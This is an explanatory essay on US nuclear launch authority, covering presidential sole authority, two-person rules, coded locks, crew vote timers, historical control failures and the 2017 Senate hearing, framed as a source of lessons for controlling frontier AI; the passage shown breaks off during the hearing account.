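# Two-Person Rules and the President's Sole Authority over Nuclear Launch, and What They Offer for Controlling Frontier AI

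## How a nuclear launch order reaches the weapon

The United States can deliver nuclear weapons by land-based missile, submarine and bomber. Only the president can order their use, and no one in the cabinet, the armed forces or Congress has to agree. This power is usually called sole authority. Carrying out a launch, however, takes several people. Two officers staff each underground missile control centre, and at least two of these crews have to act before a missile leaves its silo. A submarine launch takes four people.

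The two-person rule for crews and weapons grew out of planners' fear that an officer might fire without orders. The president's sole authority grew out of an early fear of generals and a later fear that an order might not get out before Soviet missiles landed. Anyone who wants to use these arrangements to control frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) has to ask which of the two rules they would be borrowing.

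### From the president to the crew

Most of the work behind a launch order happens long before anyone gives it. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's history and analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, draws on interviews with former officials and traces the planning back to the president, who issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, turn that guidance into narrower instructions. Military planners then match weapons to targets, while lawyers check each option against the law of armed conflict. Strategic Command, the headquarters in Omaha responsible for the nuclear mission, keeps the strike options up to date.

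If an enemy fires first, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to Strategic Command, to the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and to the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room. Officers there assess the warning and add progressively more senior people to a conference call, ending with the president. Ground radars may confirm the track about ten minutes after launch. Once the president wants to discuss strike options, the call becomes a formal "decision conference", which the war room's deputy director for operations runs. The president can also start the process unprompted, through the military aide who is always nearby, and the steps are then much the same without the time pressure.

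Advisers join the conference with the president only if they answer the call. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reported that in exercises and real alerts over the preceding decade, the notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. On some occasions none joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

The aide carries the "football", a briefcase weighing about 40 pounds. It contains the "black book" of strike options, which planners cut down to a short menu after Jimmy Carter complained that the original was too dense to use in a hurry. Knight-Boyle writes that the case also holds communications equipment, but according to a caption in Blair's article, it does not. The president may reject every option in the book and ask for a new one. Strategic Command can put together a small strike fairly quickly, with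 a shortened legal review, but a crisis would leave no time to plan a new strike with hundreds of weapons.

To give the order, the president has to prove who he is. He or his aide carries a plastic card called the biscuit, with a code that the National Security Agency reportedly generates each day. According to War on the Rocks, the duty officer in the war room reads out a sequence of letters and the president gives the matching response from the card. This authentication checks that the order comes from someone entitled to give it, but not whether the order is lawful or wise. The military holds the separate codes that release the weapons.

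The war room then converts the president's choice into an emergency action message, an encrypted order reportedly only about 150 characters long. It contains the number of the war plan, the time to fire, the codes that unlock the weapons and separate authentication codes. Crews on submarines and in the missile fields take a sealed card from a safe and compare it with the message. If the two match, they enter the plan and turn their keys at the set time. Blair pointed out that every code in the message comes from the Pentagon war room or an alternate command centre, so a match shows only that the message came from a place that holds the codes. The crews take it as proof that the president gave the order, but they have to trust that somebody there has authenticated the president.

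The published timings show that the system was designed for speed. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, cites analysts who estimate that after detection, assessment and transmission the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. By Blair's account, in some high-threat situations the president would get a briefing as short as 30 seconds, then have six minutes or less to deliberate. Blair also estimated that authentication takes a few seconds and sending the order a couple of minutes (Knight-Boyle allows one). The silo crews need a little over a minute for their checklist. As many as 400 missiles could be in the air within five minutes of the president's order, and submarines could fire after about 15 minutes.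 Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight. Bombers already on full alert would need about eight hours to come near their targets.

These numbers deserve some caution because Blair, a former launch officer, is the source for much of what others have published on the subject. The deadline applies only if the president wants to fire the silo missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that American forces could absorb a first attack and still retaliate, and that no rule obliges a president to launch on warning.

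### The secretary, the chairman and Strategic Command

The defense secretary may advise the president on a nuclear launch but plays no formal part in authorising it, according to Stephen Schwartz, a nuclear weapons specialist quoted in The War Zone's *Does The President Need The Defense Secretary To Launch A Nuclear Strike?* (2024). Schwartz was responding to Senator Tom Cotton's description of the secretary as the "key link" between the president and the uniformed military, including in the nuclear chain of command. The secretary's role had come into question in January 2024, when Lloyd Austin, who then held the post, was in hospital for several days before the White House found out.

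Cotton's belief has some documentary basis. Pentagon Directive 5100.30, from the early 1970s, set out a chain of command from the president to the secretary of defense and, through the Joint Chiefs, to the commanders in the field. For the nuclear war plan, however, it set up a separate channel, from the "National Command Authorities" through the chairman to the executing commanders. It defined those authorities as the president and the secretary, or their alternates and successors, but did not make clear whether both had to act.

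The U.S. Naval Institute's *Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, written by a former member of the command system, interprets the president and the secretary of defense as a two-person rule at the top. In this account, the secretary must agree that a strike is warranted, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs must then verify both men's identities and judge whether the targets suit the threat. The only source it cites for pairing the president with the secretary is directive 5100.30.

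*The President and the Bomb, Part III* (Wellerstein, 2017) tries to settle whether a launch order must pass through the secretary of defense. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, had earlier allowed that the secretary might be a necessary link between the political and military sides. Blair told him emphatically that this was a red herring, but Wellerstein wanted a document. He found one in Air Force doctrine of May 2015, under which the president's order goes "via the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff" to the combatant commanders and on to the forces, without passing through the secretary. Wellerstein and his colleagues at the programme *Radiolab* also asked William Perry, a former defense secretary, who said that the secretary was not in the chain and that a secretary's objection would have no effect in law or in practice.

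Blair believed that David Packard, then deputy defense secretary, had issued the old directive mainly to force the armed services to spend money on command centres that might survive a Soviet attack. In operation, Blair held, the directive sent the launch order from the war room straight to the crews and left the secretary as an adviser whom the president could choose whether to consult. He repeated this description in *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020), where the chain runs from the president through the war room directly to the commanders of the submarines, bombers and missiles.

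The Congressional Research Service has changed its account of the secretary of defense's role. It wrote in its *Defense Primer* (2018) that the secretary would "possibly" contribute by confirming that the order came from the president, though an officer in the war room could do the same, and it kept the point in the 2021 edition. Brookings (2020) likewise had "the Secretary of Defense or other official" verify the order. The current edition of the primer gives the secretary no confirming role. The deletion is only weak evidence that the procedure changed. Wellerstein observed that the Service appears to work entirely from open publications, so it repeats any confusion in them.

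On the open evidence, Blair and Wellerstein have the better case. Some doubt remains because later versions of the directive appear to be classified and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2014, but the doctrine and a man who held the job both support them. In the Brookings and congressional accounts, the secretary confirms that the order came from the president. A duty officer could do this authentication, and it carries no right to object. When James Mattis resigned as defense secretary, the Union of Concerned Scientists noted that many people had trusted him to restrain a rash president, although he had no power to stop a launch order.

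Military doctrine routes the order through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but he commands no forces. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) describes his role as advisory and outside the operational chain. In September 2021, after criticism of his conduct in the last days of the first Trump administration, General Mark Milley, then chairman, wrote to Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. If the president ordered a launch, the chairman would join the decision conference to help authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed". Two members of a Harvard audience told Wellerstein that "the Chairman" in doctrine usually refers to a staff rather than one man. If so, the order passes through the officers in the war room whether or not the chairman himself is on the line.

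Strategic Command's head briefs the president on the options and their consequences. Accounts differ on what the commander does next. According to the Congressional Research Service, Strategic Command implements the order by preparing the chosen weapons. Blair wrote that the war room sends the order directly to the crews and to Omaha at the same time, and he thought any attempt by Omaha to cancel it would almost certainly come too late. Schwartz placed the commander in the chain of command but without power to approve or countermand the order. The difference affects how many senior officers could refuse an order before it reaches the crews. Among these accounts, only the U.S. Naval Institute article says a launch requires approval from anyone besides the president. It says both the secretary and the chairman must approve, but the doctrine and Perry's testimony are evidence against its claim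 about the secretary.

### Where sole authority came from

No such rule governed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and George Marshall, the army chief of staff, approved the directive of 25 July 1945. It allowed the air force to drop the first bomb on any of four cities once the weather permitted after about 3 August, and to drop more as they became ready. Harry Truman had accepted the plan without giving the final order. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, later called the president's part "one of noninterference".

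On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported in a memorandum that a third bomb would be ready for use after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on it, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That same day, Truman told his cabinet that the atomic bombing would stop. According to the diary of his commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. Knight-Boyle treats Marshall's note, an order to hold fire, as the first invocation of the authority that presidents hold today.

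Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved the weapons programme from the army to a civilian commission. Section 6 let the president direct the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. Custody mattered because the bombs of the time had no locks, so whoever had one could set it off. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, the defense secretary, James Forrestal, pressed for military custody. Truman replied that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. That September the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of NSC-30, a policy paper that reserved the decision to use atomic weapons in war to the "Chief Executive".

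Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither the United States nor Britain could use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. That requirement lapsed with the act of 1946, and presidents refused to restore it. In December 1950, amid talk of using atomic weapons in Korea, the British prime minister Clement Attlee sought a written promise of consultation, but Truman offered only his "desire" to keep him informed. In 1958 Eisenhower agreed to procedures for a joint decision with Britain, but the wording made consultation depend on the circumstances at the time. The NATO guidelines of 1962 promised consultation "if time permits". Later presidents have kept the same freedom, and a 2024 Defense Department report to Congress reaffirmed the president's sole authority over nuclear use.

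### How much is law

NSC-30, which reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, is a statement of executive policy. The 1946 act dealt with making the weapons and transferring them to the armed forces, and as Knight-Boyle notes, it did not require the president's approval for each use. Truman therefore overstated the case when he said that only the president could authorise the bomb's use "by law", as did a 1951 State Department paper that traced the power to statute. The Congressional Research Service traces it to the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief, and much of the argument over whether Congress could change the rule depends on that claim.

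Sole authority means that only the president may order a launch and that nobody else has to agree. The first rule rests on NSC-30 and its successors, though presidents have made exceptions when it suited them by authorising commanders in advance. The second exists mostly because no statute requires the president to consult anyone or obtain a second approval. This holds even for first use, the use of a nuclear weapon before an enemy has used one, where the Service sees no legal barrier apart from the laws of armed conflict. John F. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the decision to be the president's. According to the American record of the talk, "History had given him this power."

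### The always/never dilemma

A country that relies on nuclear deterrence wants its weapons always to work when an authorized person orders their use, and never otherwise. These aims conflict because most measures that serve one make the other harder to achieve, a problem specialists call the always/never dilemma. For example, a lock that stops a rogue officer may also stop a loyal one who has lost contact with headquarters.

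Predelegation, the practice of authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, made a nuclear response to an attack more certain but weakened the president's control over it. In the 1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient means of sending an order to its forces, so a surprise attack might have killed the president before he could respond. In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him or had no time to try. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian attack could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Standing orders of the period went further and called for a full nuclear response against both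 the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson's advisers unanimously urged him to revise them in 1968.

Better technology allowed successive administrations to take back the delegated authority, and the last formal delegation appears to have ended in 1992. In the late 1940s Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers, expected to need 40 to 45 days to get ready for war. By 1957 it planned on two hours, and warning and communications had also improved. Truman had reserved the decision for himself to prevent needless use, but defenders of sole authority now argue mainly that the president must be able to respond fast.

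Both halves of the dilemma depend on what counts as a proper order, and in the United States an order is proper if it comes from the president. The launch system can therefore work as designed and still carry out a terrible decision. Blair considered the concentration of authority in a civilian president a virtue of the highest importance, but he also thought that, combined with the emphasis on speed, it would let a deranged president start a nuclear war that no one else could veto or stop.

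## How the two-person rule and coded locks work

After the president gives a valid order, no member of a missile crew can carry it out alone, and for most weapons the crew also needs a code that it does not hold in advance. The Defense Department calls these measures "use control". They include the design of the launch equipment, locks inside the weapons, and rules about who must be present.

### Who counts as the second person

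The Department of Defense set out the two-person rule in a 1996 manual, and the wording has barely changed since. At least two authorised people must be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon. They must know the safety and security requirements and be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task being performed". The U.S. Air Force's current rules for land-based missiles, *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), extend the requirement to certain components. They also apply in wartime, and the Air Force cannot loosen them on its own.

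The U.S. Air Force calls its version the two-person concept. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires each member of a two-person team to know the task's safety requirements, be trained for and assigned to the job, and be able to spot a wrong act promptly. Each member also needs certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and a guard at the entrance cannot form one with someone inside. An unqualified technician may enter to do a particular task only if a two-person team escorts them.

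Certification can lapse at short notice. According to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016), an account of life on the Minuteman force, a death in the family, bad debts or a prescription drug that causes drowsiness can take an officer off duty until a commander reinstates him. Clinics mark the medical records of crew members and their families so that doctors know to report these problems. Crew members must also report their own and watch for signs of trouble in others.

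The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars anyone with access to a category of secrets called Sigma 14 from any two-person team that could reach a weapon. An earlier version, *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), defined Sigma 14 as information about how someone might deliberately set off a weapon without authority, including ways around the safeguards. The ban makes sense if the second person's job is to notice a wrong act, since someone who knows how to bypass the safeguards could do something that an ordinary partner would not recognise.

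The rule applies in "no-lone zones", which commanders mark out around weapons and critical components. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper, even if he touches nothing. But a team member may go briefly out of sight if the task requires it, or use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon. Teams may also depart from the rule in an emergency that threatens people or the weapon's security, though a war exercise does not count as an emergency.

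The Air Force applies the same idea to information. Its rules forbid any individual, or even any team of code couriers, to handle a combination of codes and devices that would reveal what someone needs to enable or launch a weapon. The U.S. Air Force (2020) instruction that now contains the two-person concept requires commanders to divide both handling and knowledge of critical components. Anyone who has seen the current launch codes needs an escort to enter a silo or control centre that contains them.

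### Inside a Minuteman control centre

Two officers work 24-hour shifts about 60 feet underground, Stars and Stripes (2025) reported after a demonstration at the Air Force's missile range in California. Before a new crew can come down, the guard upstairs has to give the officers a code showing who he is and that nobody is forcing him to make the call.

A small red steel box in the middle of the room holds the launch keys and the documents for authenticating an order. When crews change, the incoming officers check its contents and each put their own combination lock on it, so that neither can open it alone. They then examine the seals on the launch panels and switches with a special viewer. Removing a panel or working a switch breaks its seal. Only a two-person team may apply a seal, and a team must inspect the seals at every crew change, or every 24 hours if the crew has not changed.

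These precautions let one officer sleep for most of a quiet shift, with the lock and seals taking the place of a second person on watch. U.S. Air Force rules allow this as long as the box is locked and the seals are intact. Both officers must be awake and able to detect an unauthorised act if the box is open with the authenticators inside, if a code may have leaked, if the blast door is unsecured or if almost anyone else is in the room. The same applies if theirs is the only centre still able to monitor and stop the squadron's missiles.

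When an emergency action message arrives, both officers must authenticate it before either starts a launch command. They then unlock the missiles with a code from the message, a step the Air Force calls enabling. In Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, published by the missile wing in Wyoming, one officer compares this step to cocking a pistol. Firing is a separate action. In the older control centres, each officer had a key, and the two switches were 12 feet apart to keep one person from turning both, as the National Park Service explains at a preserved site. A former launch officer has said that a single person could defeat that separation. Wiese describes a newer arrangement in which the crew must turn one key and three other switches at the same moment, which takes four hands.

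### Votes, timers and cancellations

Turning the keys sends what the Air Force calls a launch vote to missiles in the squadron, rather than launching a missile directly. Each control centre is responsible for ten missiles, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting*, and five centres make up a squadron. Wiese reports that a launch takes votes from two separate crews. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* gives the same rule for the older Minuteman II, except that the second approval could come from an airborne command post.

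However, the safety rules require a "one-vote timer" of at least 30 minutes, to give the other centres time to notice a single launch command and cancel it. They would not need to cancel a vote that had no effect, so the rule implies that one crew's vote starts the timer and that the missile will fire when it runs out unless another centre intervenes. A second vote removes the delay. On this reading, the second crew can consent either by voting or by not objecting before the timer runs out.

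Such an arrangement has an obvious purpose in a nuclear war. If an attack had destroyed four of the five centres, the survivors could still carry out the president's order, only more slowly. The price is that protection against a rogue crew depends on someone else being alert and connected. Much of the rulebook deals with this dependence:

- At least two centres must be able to monitor every missile in the squadron and to cancel a launch. Crews send a test cancellation to every missile each day, using the real code.
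- If one centre could launch a missile and no other could stop it, maintenance teams have to lock that missile's safety switch by hand or insert safing pins.
- If only one centre can still monitor and cancel, its launch panel must normally contain the cancellation code alone, with the launch codes erased.
- In a crisis, commanders can restore the launch codes to a lone centre. Two full crews then serve there together, at least two of the four officers stay awake, and both crews have to authenticate an order.

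The power to cancel is also limited. Wiese reports that several centres acting together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. Without this override, a single rebellious or captured crew could disable part of the force. A crew that thinks an order is wrong can therefore withhold its own vote but cannot stop the others from launching.

Even all the squadron's crews acting together could not be sure of stopping a launch. Wiese describes a mode in which the missiles accept radio commands from an aircraft, so that the force can still fire if its crews are dead or disloyal. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* (2020) explains that crews are prompted to enter a stand-down command every six hours. If nobody responds within ten minutes, the missiles switch to accepting the aircraft's radio commands. They do not fire by themselves,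 because the aircraft still has to send a valid launch code.

### Submarines and bombers

A submarine has only one crew and may be out of contact, so no neighbouring centre can cancel its launch. The Navy instead involves more people in the launch procedure. By Blair's account, the captain, the executive officer and two others authenticate the message, which also contains the combination to an onboard safe. The safe holds a key the crew needs to fire the missiles. The four live together for months at sea, and the other three answer to the captain, so they are less independent of one another than two missile crews miles apart. But they still need the combination from outside the boat.

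A bomber's crew has to arm its weapons in flight, which also requires a code from outside. The U.S. Air Force (2024) has separate safety rules for the B-2 and B-52, the two bombers that carry nuclear weapons. The two-person rule is harder to apply to smaller aircraft, because a fighter may have only one seat. The 1996 manual made an exception for alert flying in such aircraft. The Air Force's 2013 instruction contains no such explicit exception, but it forbids a pilot with only interim certification to fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that a fully certified pilot may do so. Once that pilot has taken off, nobody is beside him to detect an unauthorised act, so the lock on the bomb matters more on these aircraft than anywhere else.

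### Why the United States put locks on its weapons

By 1960 the United States had placed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them for allied forces to deliver. American custodians were supposed to keep control of the weapons until the president released them. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases that year found that this control sometimes amounted to a lone American sentry near an allied aircraft already carrying an American bomb. Allied officers might seize a weapon in a crisis, or a coup might put one in the hands of a new government. American commanders were also a concern, because Eisenhower had delegated authority to them and Bundy had warned Kennedy about it.

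Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, had been working on a lock that would open only with a code. In June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered such devices for the weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, argued that the locks would help deter the forces holding the weapons from using them without authorisation in a period of high tension. Many officers disliked the idea because a lock might leave them with useless weapons in a war, which is the "always" side of the always/never dilemma.

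The device became known as a permissive action link. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes it as a device in the warhead that keeps the pre-arming circuits from working until someone enters the right code. Pre-arming makes a later arming or release signal effective. The manual gives the device's purpose as only delaying someone who deliberately tries to cause a nuclear explosion without authority. A thief with enough time and skill might get past any lock, so designers added other protections. One lets a custodian disable critical parts on command, and another can detect tampering and disable the weapon by itself.

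The same manual lists two related systems. One keeps the pre-arming circuits of bombs and cruise missiles from working without a code. The other keeps land-based missiles from launching without one. A decoder inside each Minuteman missile receives the code and moves step by step to the armed position. Crews test the decoder daily with a different code that stops it just short of arming.

At allied bases, the locks supplement an older system of custody. Before an allied unit can use an American weapon, the allied crew must receive a message through NATO commanders, and the American custodians must receive a separate one through American commanders. The custodians keep the weapon until both messages are valid. An ally can therefore refuse to use a weapon but cannot use one without American consent.

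The Navy resisted coded locks for much longer. Its officers argued that missiles were hard to steal from a submarine at sea and that a submarine cut off from headquarters must still be able to retaliate. The 1996 manual mentions codes for cruise missiles on submarines but lists none for submarine-launched ballistic missiles, which carried a large share of the country's warheads. In 1997, after a review ordered in the early 1990s, the Navy adopted the locked safe whose combination comes with the launch message. Until then, the officers of a missile submarine had everything they needed to launch, and only their own procedures prevented an unauthorized launch.

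A coded lock and a two-person rule protect against different people. With two keys, the officers together have the physical means to act, so the rule relies on at least one of them refusing. With a lock, the crew cannot act until someone elsewhere supplies the code, even if all its members agree. A lock does not protect against whoever holds the codes, such as the staff of the Pentagon war room.

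### The arithmetic of shared control

The Defense Department's 2013 directive defined "prevent" as minimising the chance of an event, without assuring that it will not happen. Simple calculations show how much a second person might reduce the chance of an unauthorised launch, and how much less reliable he might make an authorised one. The probabilities below are invented, because nobody can measure how many officers would join a rogue launch.

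Suppose each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to take part in an unauthorized launch. If the two decide independently, the chance that both are willing is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. Now suppose that a willing first officer has a 1 in 10 chance of winning over the second by argument, threats or a convincing lie about the order. The chance that both take part becomes 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000. The second officer still reduces the risk tenfold, but the risk is a hundred times higher than if the two decided independently. The benefit of a second officer therefore depends largely on how hard it is for one officer to influence the other.

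Requiring a second centre to agree multiplies the protection again, but again only if the crews decide separately. A squadron of five centres has ten pairs that could cooperate. If each crew has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going rogue, the chance that some pair would do so is about 10 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. But if a rogue crew could telephone the other four and had a one in ten chance of persuading each, it would find at least one accomplice about 34% of the time. Any of the five crews might start the plot, so the chance rises to about 1.7 in 10,000. That is higher than the 1 in 10,000 risk from a single crew that needs no second vote, because more crews mean more possible ringleaders and recruits.

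The other half of the calculation concerns valid orders. Suppose each officer would carry one out 98% of the time, allowing for illness, confusion and refusal. Both officers in a centre would then act 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, of the time. If the launch depended on a single centre, about one order in 25 would fail. With five centres, any two of which are enough, the order fails only if none or just one of them acts:

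0.0396⁵ + 5 × 0.9604 × 0.0396⁴ ≈ 0.000012

The order succeeds more than 99.99% of the time. This is an example of k-of-n consent, in which any k of n key-holders can approve an action and fewer than k cannot. Changing k shifts the balance between the two dangers:

| Centres that must vote, out of five | Chance that a valid order succeeds | Chance of an unauthorised launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99999% | 5 in 10,000 |
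| 2 | 99.999% | 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 99.94% | 1 in 100 billion |
| 5 | 82% | 1 in 100 billion billion |

The last column assumes that each crew has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going rogue and that crews do not influence one another. Requiring two votes instead of one barely reduces reliability and cuts the risk of a rogue launch 5,000-fold. Requiring all five would give any one crew a veto, and almost one valid order in five would fail. On these numbers, requiring two votes out of five looks sensible, and so does having spare key-holders, since a rule that needed two particular centres would succeed only about 92% of the time.

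The one-vote timer would also let a lone rogue crew launch if all the other centres failed to cancel within 30 minutes. If each would cancel 96% of the time, four of them would all fail only about 2.5 times in a million, and the combined risk of a rogue crew and no cancellation is roughly 1 in 800 million. With just one other centre in contact, the minimum under the rules, that risk rises to about 8 in a million. The timer therefore adds very little risk when the squadron is in good order and much more when it is damaged.

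The military has real figures for how reliably crews carry out valid orders, but they are classified. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examined a Strategic Command instruction that his institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. It requires each service to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid message and complete every step in time to commit a weapon. The services choose their own methods, and Strategic Command does not include the result when it calculates whether a weapon will reach its target. Hayes thinks this may give commanders too much confidence. The measure covers only the "always" half of the dilemma and does not estimate how often a crew might act on an invalid order.

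### Where the controls have failed

The best-known dispute is about whether the locks on the Minuteman missiles had real codes. Blair, who served as a launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the unlock code to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a wartime launch. He recalled that the crews' checklist included making sure the dials on the panel still showed zeros. He said that the command did not activate proper codes until 1977, and that Robert McNamara, who had promoted the locks as defense secretary, was furious when Blair told him about the zeros. In a 2014 statement to Congress that *Foreign Policy* published, the Air Force rejected Blair's account and said that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

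Blair's testimony is first-hand and specific, and the Air Force had an institutional reason to deny it. But he was one man remembering a procedure from three decades earlier, and a military service does not lightly issue a denial to Congress. If he was right, a lock that Washington trusted gave no protection for more than a decade because every crew knew the combination, and only the two-person rule guarded against an unauthorized launch. Strategic Air Command could have caused this without new hardware or a change in the law.

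The two-person rule has had its own lapses. In April and May 2013, launch officers at bases in North Dakota and Montana left the blast door open while one of them slept, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*, which drew on Associated Press reporting. The rules require both officers to stay awake when the door is open. The Air Force punished both members of each crew. No weapon was in danger, but one officer's presence had not stopped the other from breaking the rule. The officers in each crew had gone along with it together, and the independent calculation leaves out that kind of influence.

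A larger case followed in January 2014, when the Air Force disclosed that dozens of launch officers in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests, texting one another the answers, or had known of the cheating. Again, nobody had tried to launch anything. But the system's safety relies on officers reporting one another's failings, and these officers had put their shared interest in high scores first.

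The most serious failure involved weapons in storage. In August 2007 airmen at Minot in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a B-52, believing they carried dummies, and a crew flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours. Several teams had handled the missiles in turn without making the check that would have revealed the warheads. The Associated Press reported that the Air Force then issued a 153-page instruction that tightened labelling and inspection and made a single munitions officer responsible for custody. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force also relieved four senior officers of command and withdrew one bomb wing's certification for its wartime mission.

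No one at Minot meant to do anything unauthorised. The second person failed as a check because he shared the first person's mistake about what was on the aircraft. Responsibility for checking had been spread over several teams, which let each assume that another had done it, so part of the remedy was to put one officer in charge. Elsewhere the Air Force tries to keep checkers independent of the work they check. Before certain missile tests, a two-person team must make a final inspection of the silo, and no one who helped prepare it may be on the team.

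### What the officers check

The safety rules forbid a crew to fire without an authentic order, but they include no step where the officers consider the target, the reason for the strike or the state of mind of the person who ordered it. The officers would learn little about any of these from the short coded message.

Wellerstein quotes the 2015 edition of Air Force doctrine, under which the decision to use nuclear weapons "will always be a political decision and not a military one". Crew selection follows the same division. According to Wiese, the Personnel Reliability Program removes both people who might launch without an order from the president and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered.

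## The 2017 Senate hearing on launch authority

Launch officers leave it to people above them to judge whether an order is lawful and wise. On 14 November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee spent just under two hours asking three witnesses what those people would do. Robert Kehler, a retired general, had led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, had studied civilian control of the military for about thirty years. Brian McKeon had been acting head of the Pentagon's policy office under Barack Obama. The committee's official transcript, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), also contains their written answers to later questions.

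### Why the committee met

In August 2017 President Trump had warned that more North Korean threats would bring "fire and fury like the world has never seen", and he later spoke of having no choice but to "totally destroy" the country. His national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, had raised the possibility of a preventive war. Benjamin Cardin of Maryland, the committee's senior Democrat, said that people at his town hall meetings usually asked about economic and domestic matters, but had begun asking whether the president could order a nuclear attack without any controls. He said he wanted to tell them that the system would prevent an impulsive or irrational decision, but could not.

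The chairman, Bob Corker, was a Republican who had announced his retirement and had already voiced concern about Trump's fitness for office. Bell's *A Nuclear Reckoning* (2017) recounts that the press quickly linked those comments to the hearing. Corker presented the hearing as one of a series on the president's powers. Two weeks earlier, the secretaries of state and defense had appeared before the committee to discuss authorisations for military force, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Corker Statement at Hearing on Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). Corker said he would not support any change that weakened deterrence or unsettled allies, but he wanted to examine how sole authority works in practice.

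Corker, citing the Congressional Research Service, also said that neither chamber's foreign relations committee had met on the subject since 1976. Reif (2017), in *Senate Examines Launch Authority*, extended Corker's claim to every committee of Congress.

A House subcommittee under Clement Zablocki, a Wisconsin Democrat, held the 1976 hearings. Members had introduced several bills on first use, and Zablocki wanted to find out who could decide to use nuclear weapons in the United States, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and China. *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975), the background paper he commissioned from the Congressional Research Service, concluded that the president alone had the basic authority and could delegate it to officers almost without limit.

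Members of Congress at the time worried that the president could order the first use of nuclear weapons without them. American policy excluded a first strike, meaning the opening attack of a war, but allowed first use once a conventional war was under way. They also worried that a president might have passed the decision to a commander. The Service could not find out whether any president had done so because the documents were secret, but Eisenhower had. The printed record, the House Committee on International Relations' *First use of nuclear weapons* (1976), is subtitled "preserving responsible control".

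In 2017 several senators were worried about the president himself, and Christopher Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said so bluntly. He said the committee was concerned that Trump was "so unstable" and "so volatile", and his decision-making so "quixotic", that he might order a nuclear strike wildly at odds with the national interest. He asked his colleagues to recognise "the exceptional nature of this moment". Bell complained that the witnesses all avoided this subject. That is nearly right, but McKeon later agreed with Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, that the president's posts on Twitter might lead North Korea's leader to miscalculate.

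### Kehler on refusing an order

Kehler began by arguing that deterrence depends on an adversary believing that the president can command the nuclear forces in any crisis, so Congress should be careful about changing how those forces are commanded. He said that even conflicting signals about this could leave crews confused or paralysed at a critical moment.

Kehler then reassured the senators that the armed forces do not "blindly follow orders". An order must come from someone with the authority to give it and comply with the law of armed conflict. He named three principles of that law. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military aim requires. Distinction forbids attacks directed at civilians, and proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Kehler did not expect crews to apply these principles. He had served in a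 missile launch control centre and said he'd had no way to know whether his target was legal. That judgement fell to the commander of Strategic Command, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and their lawyers.

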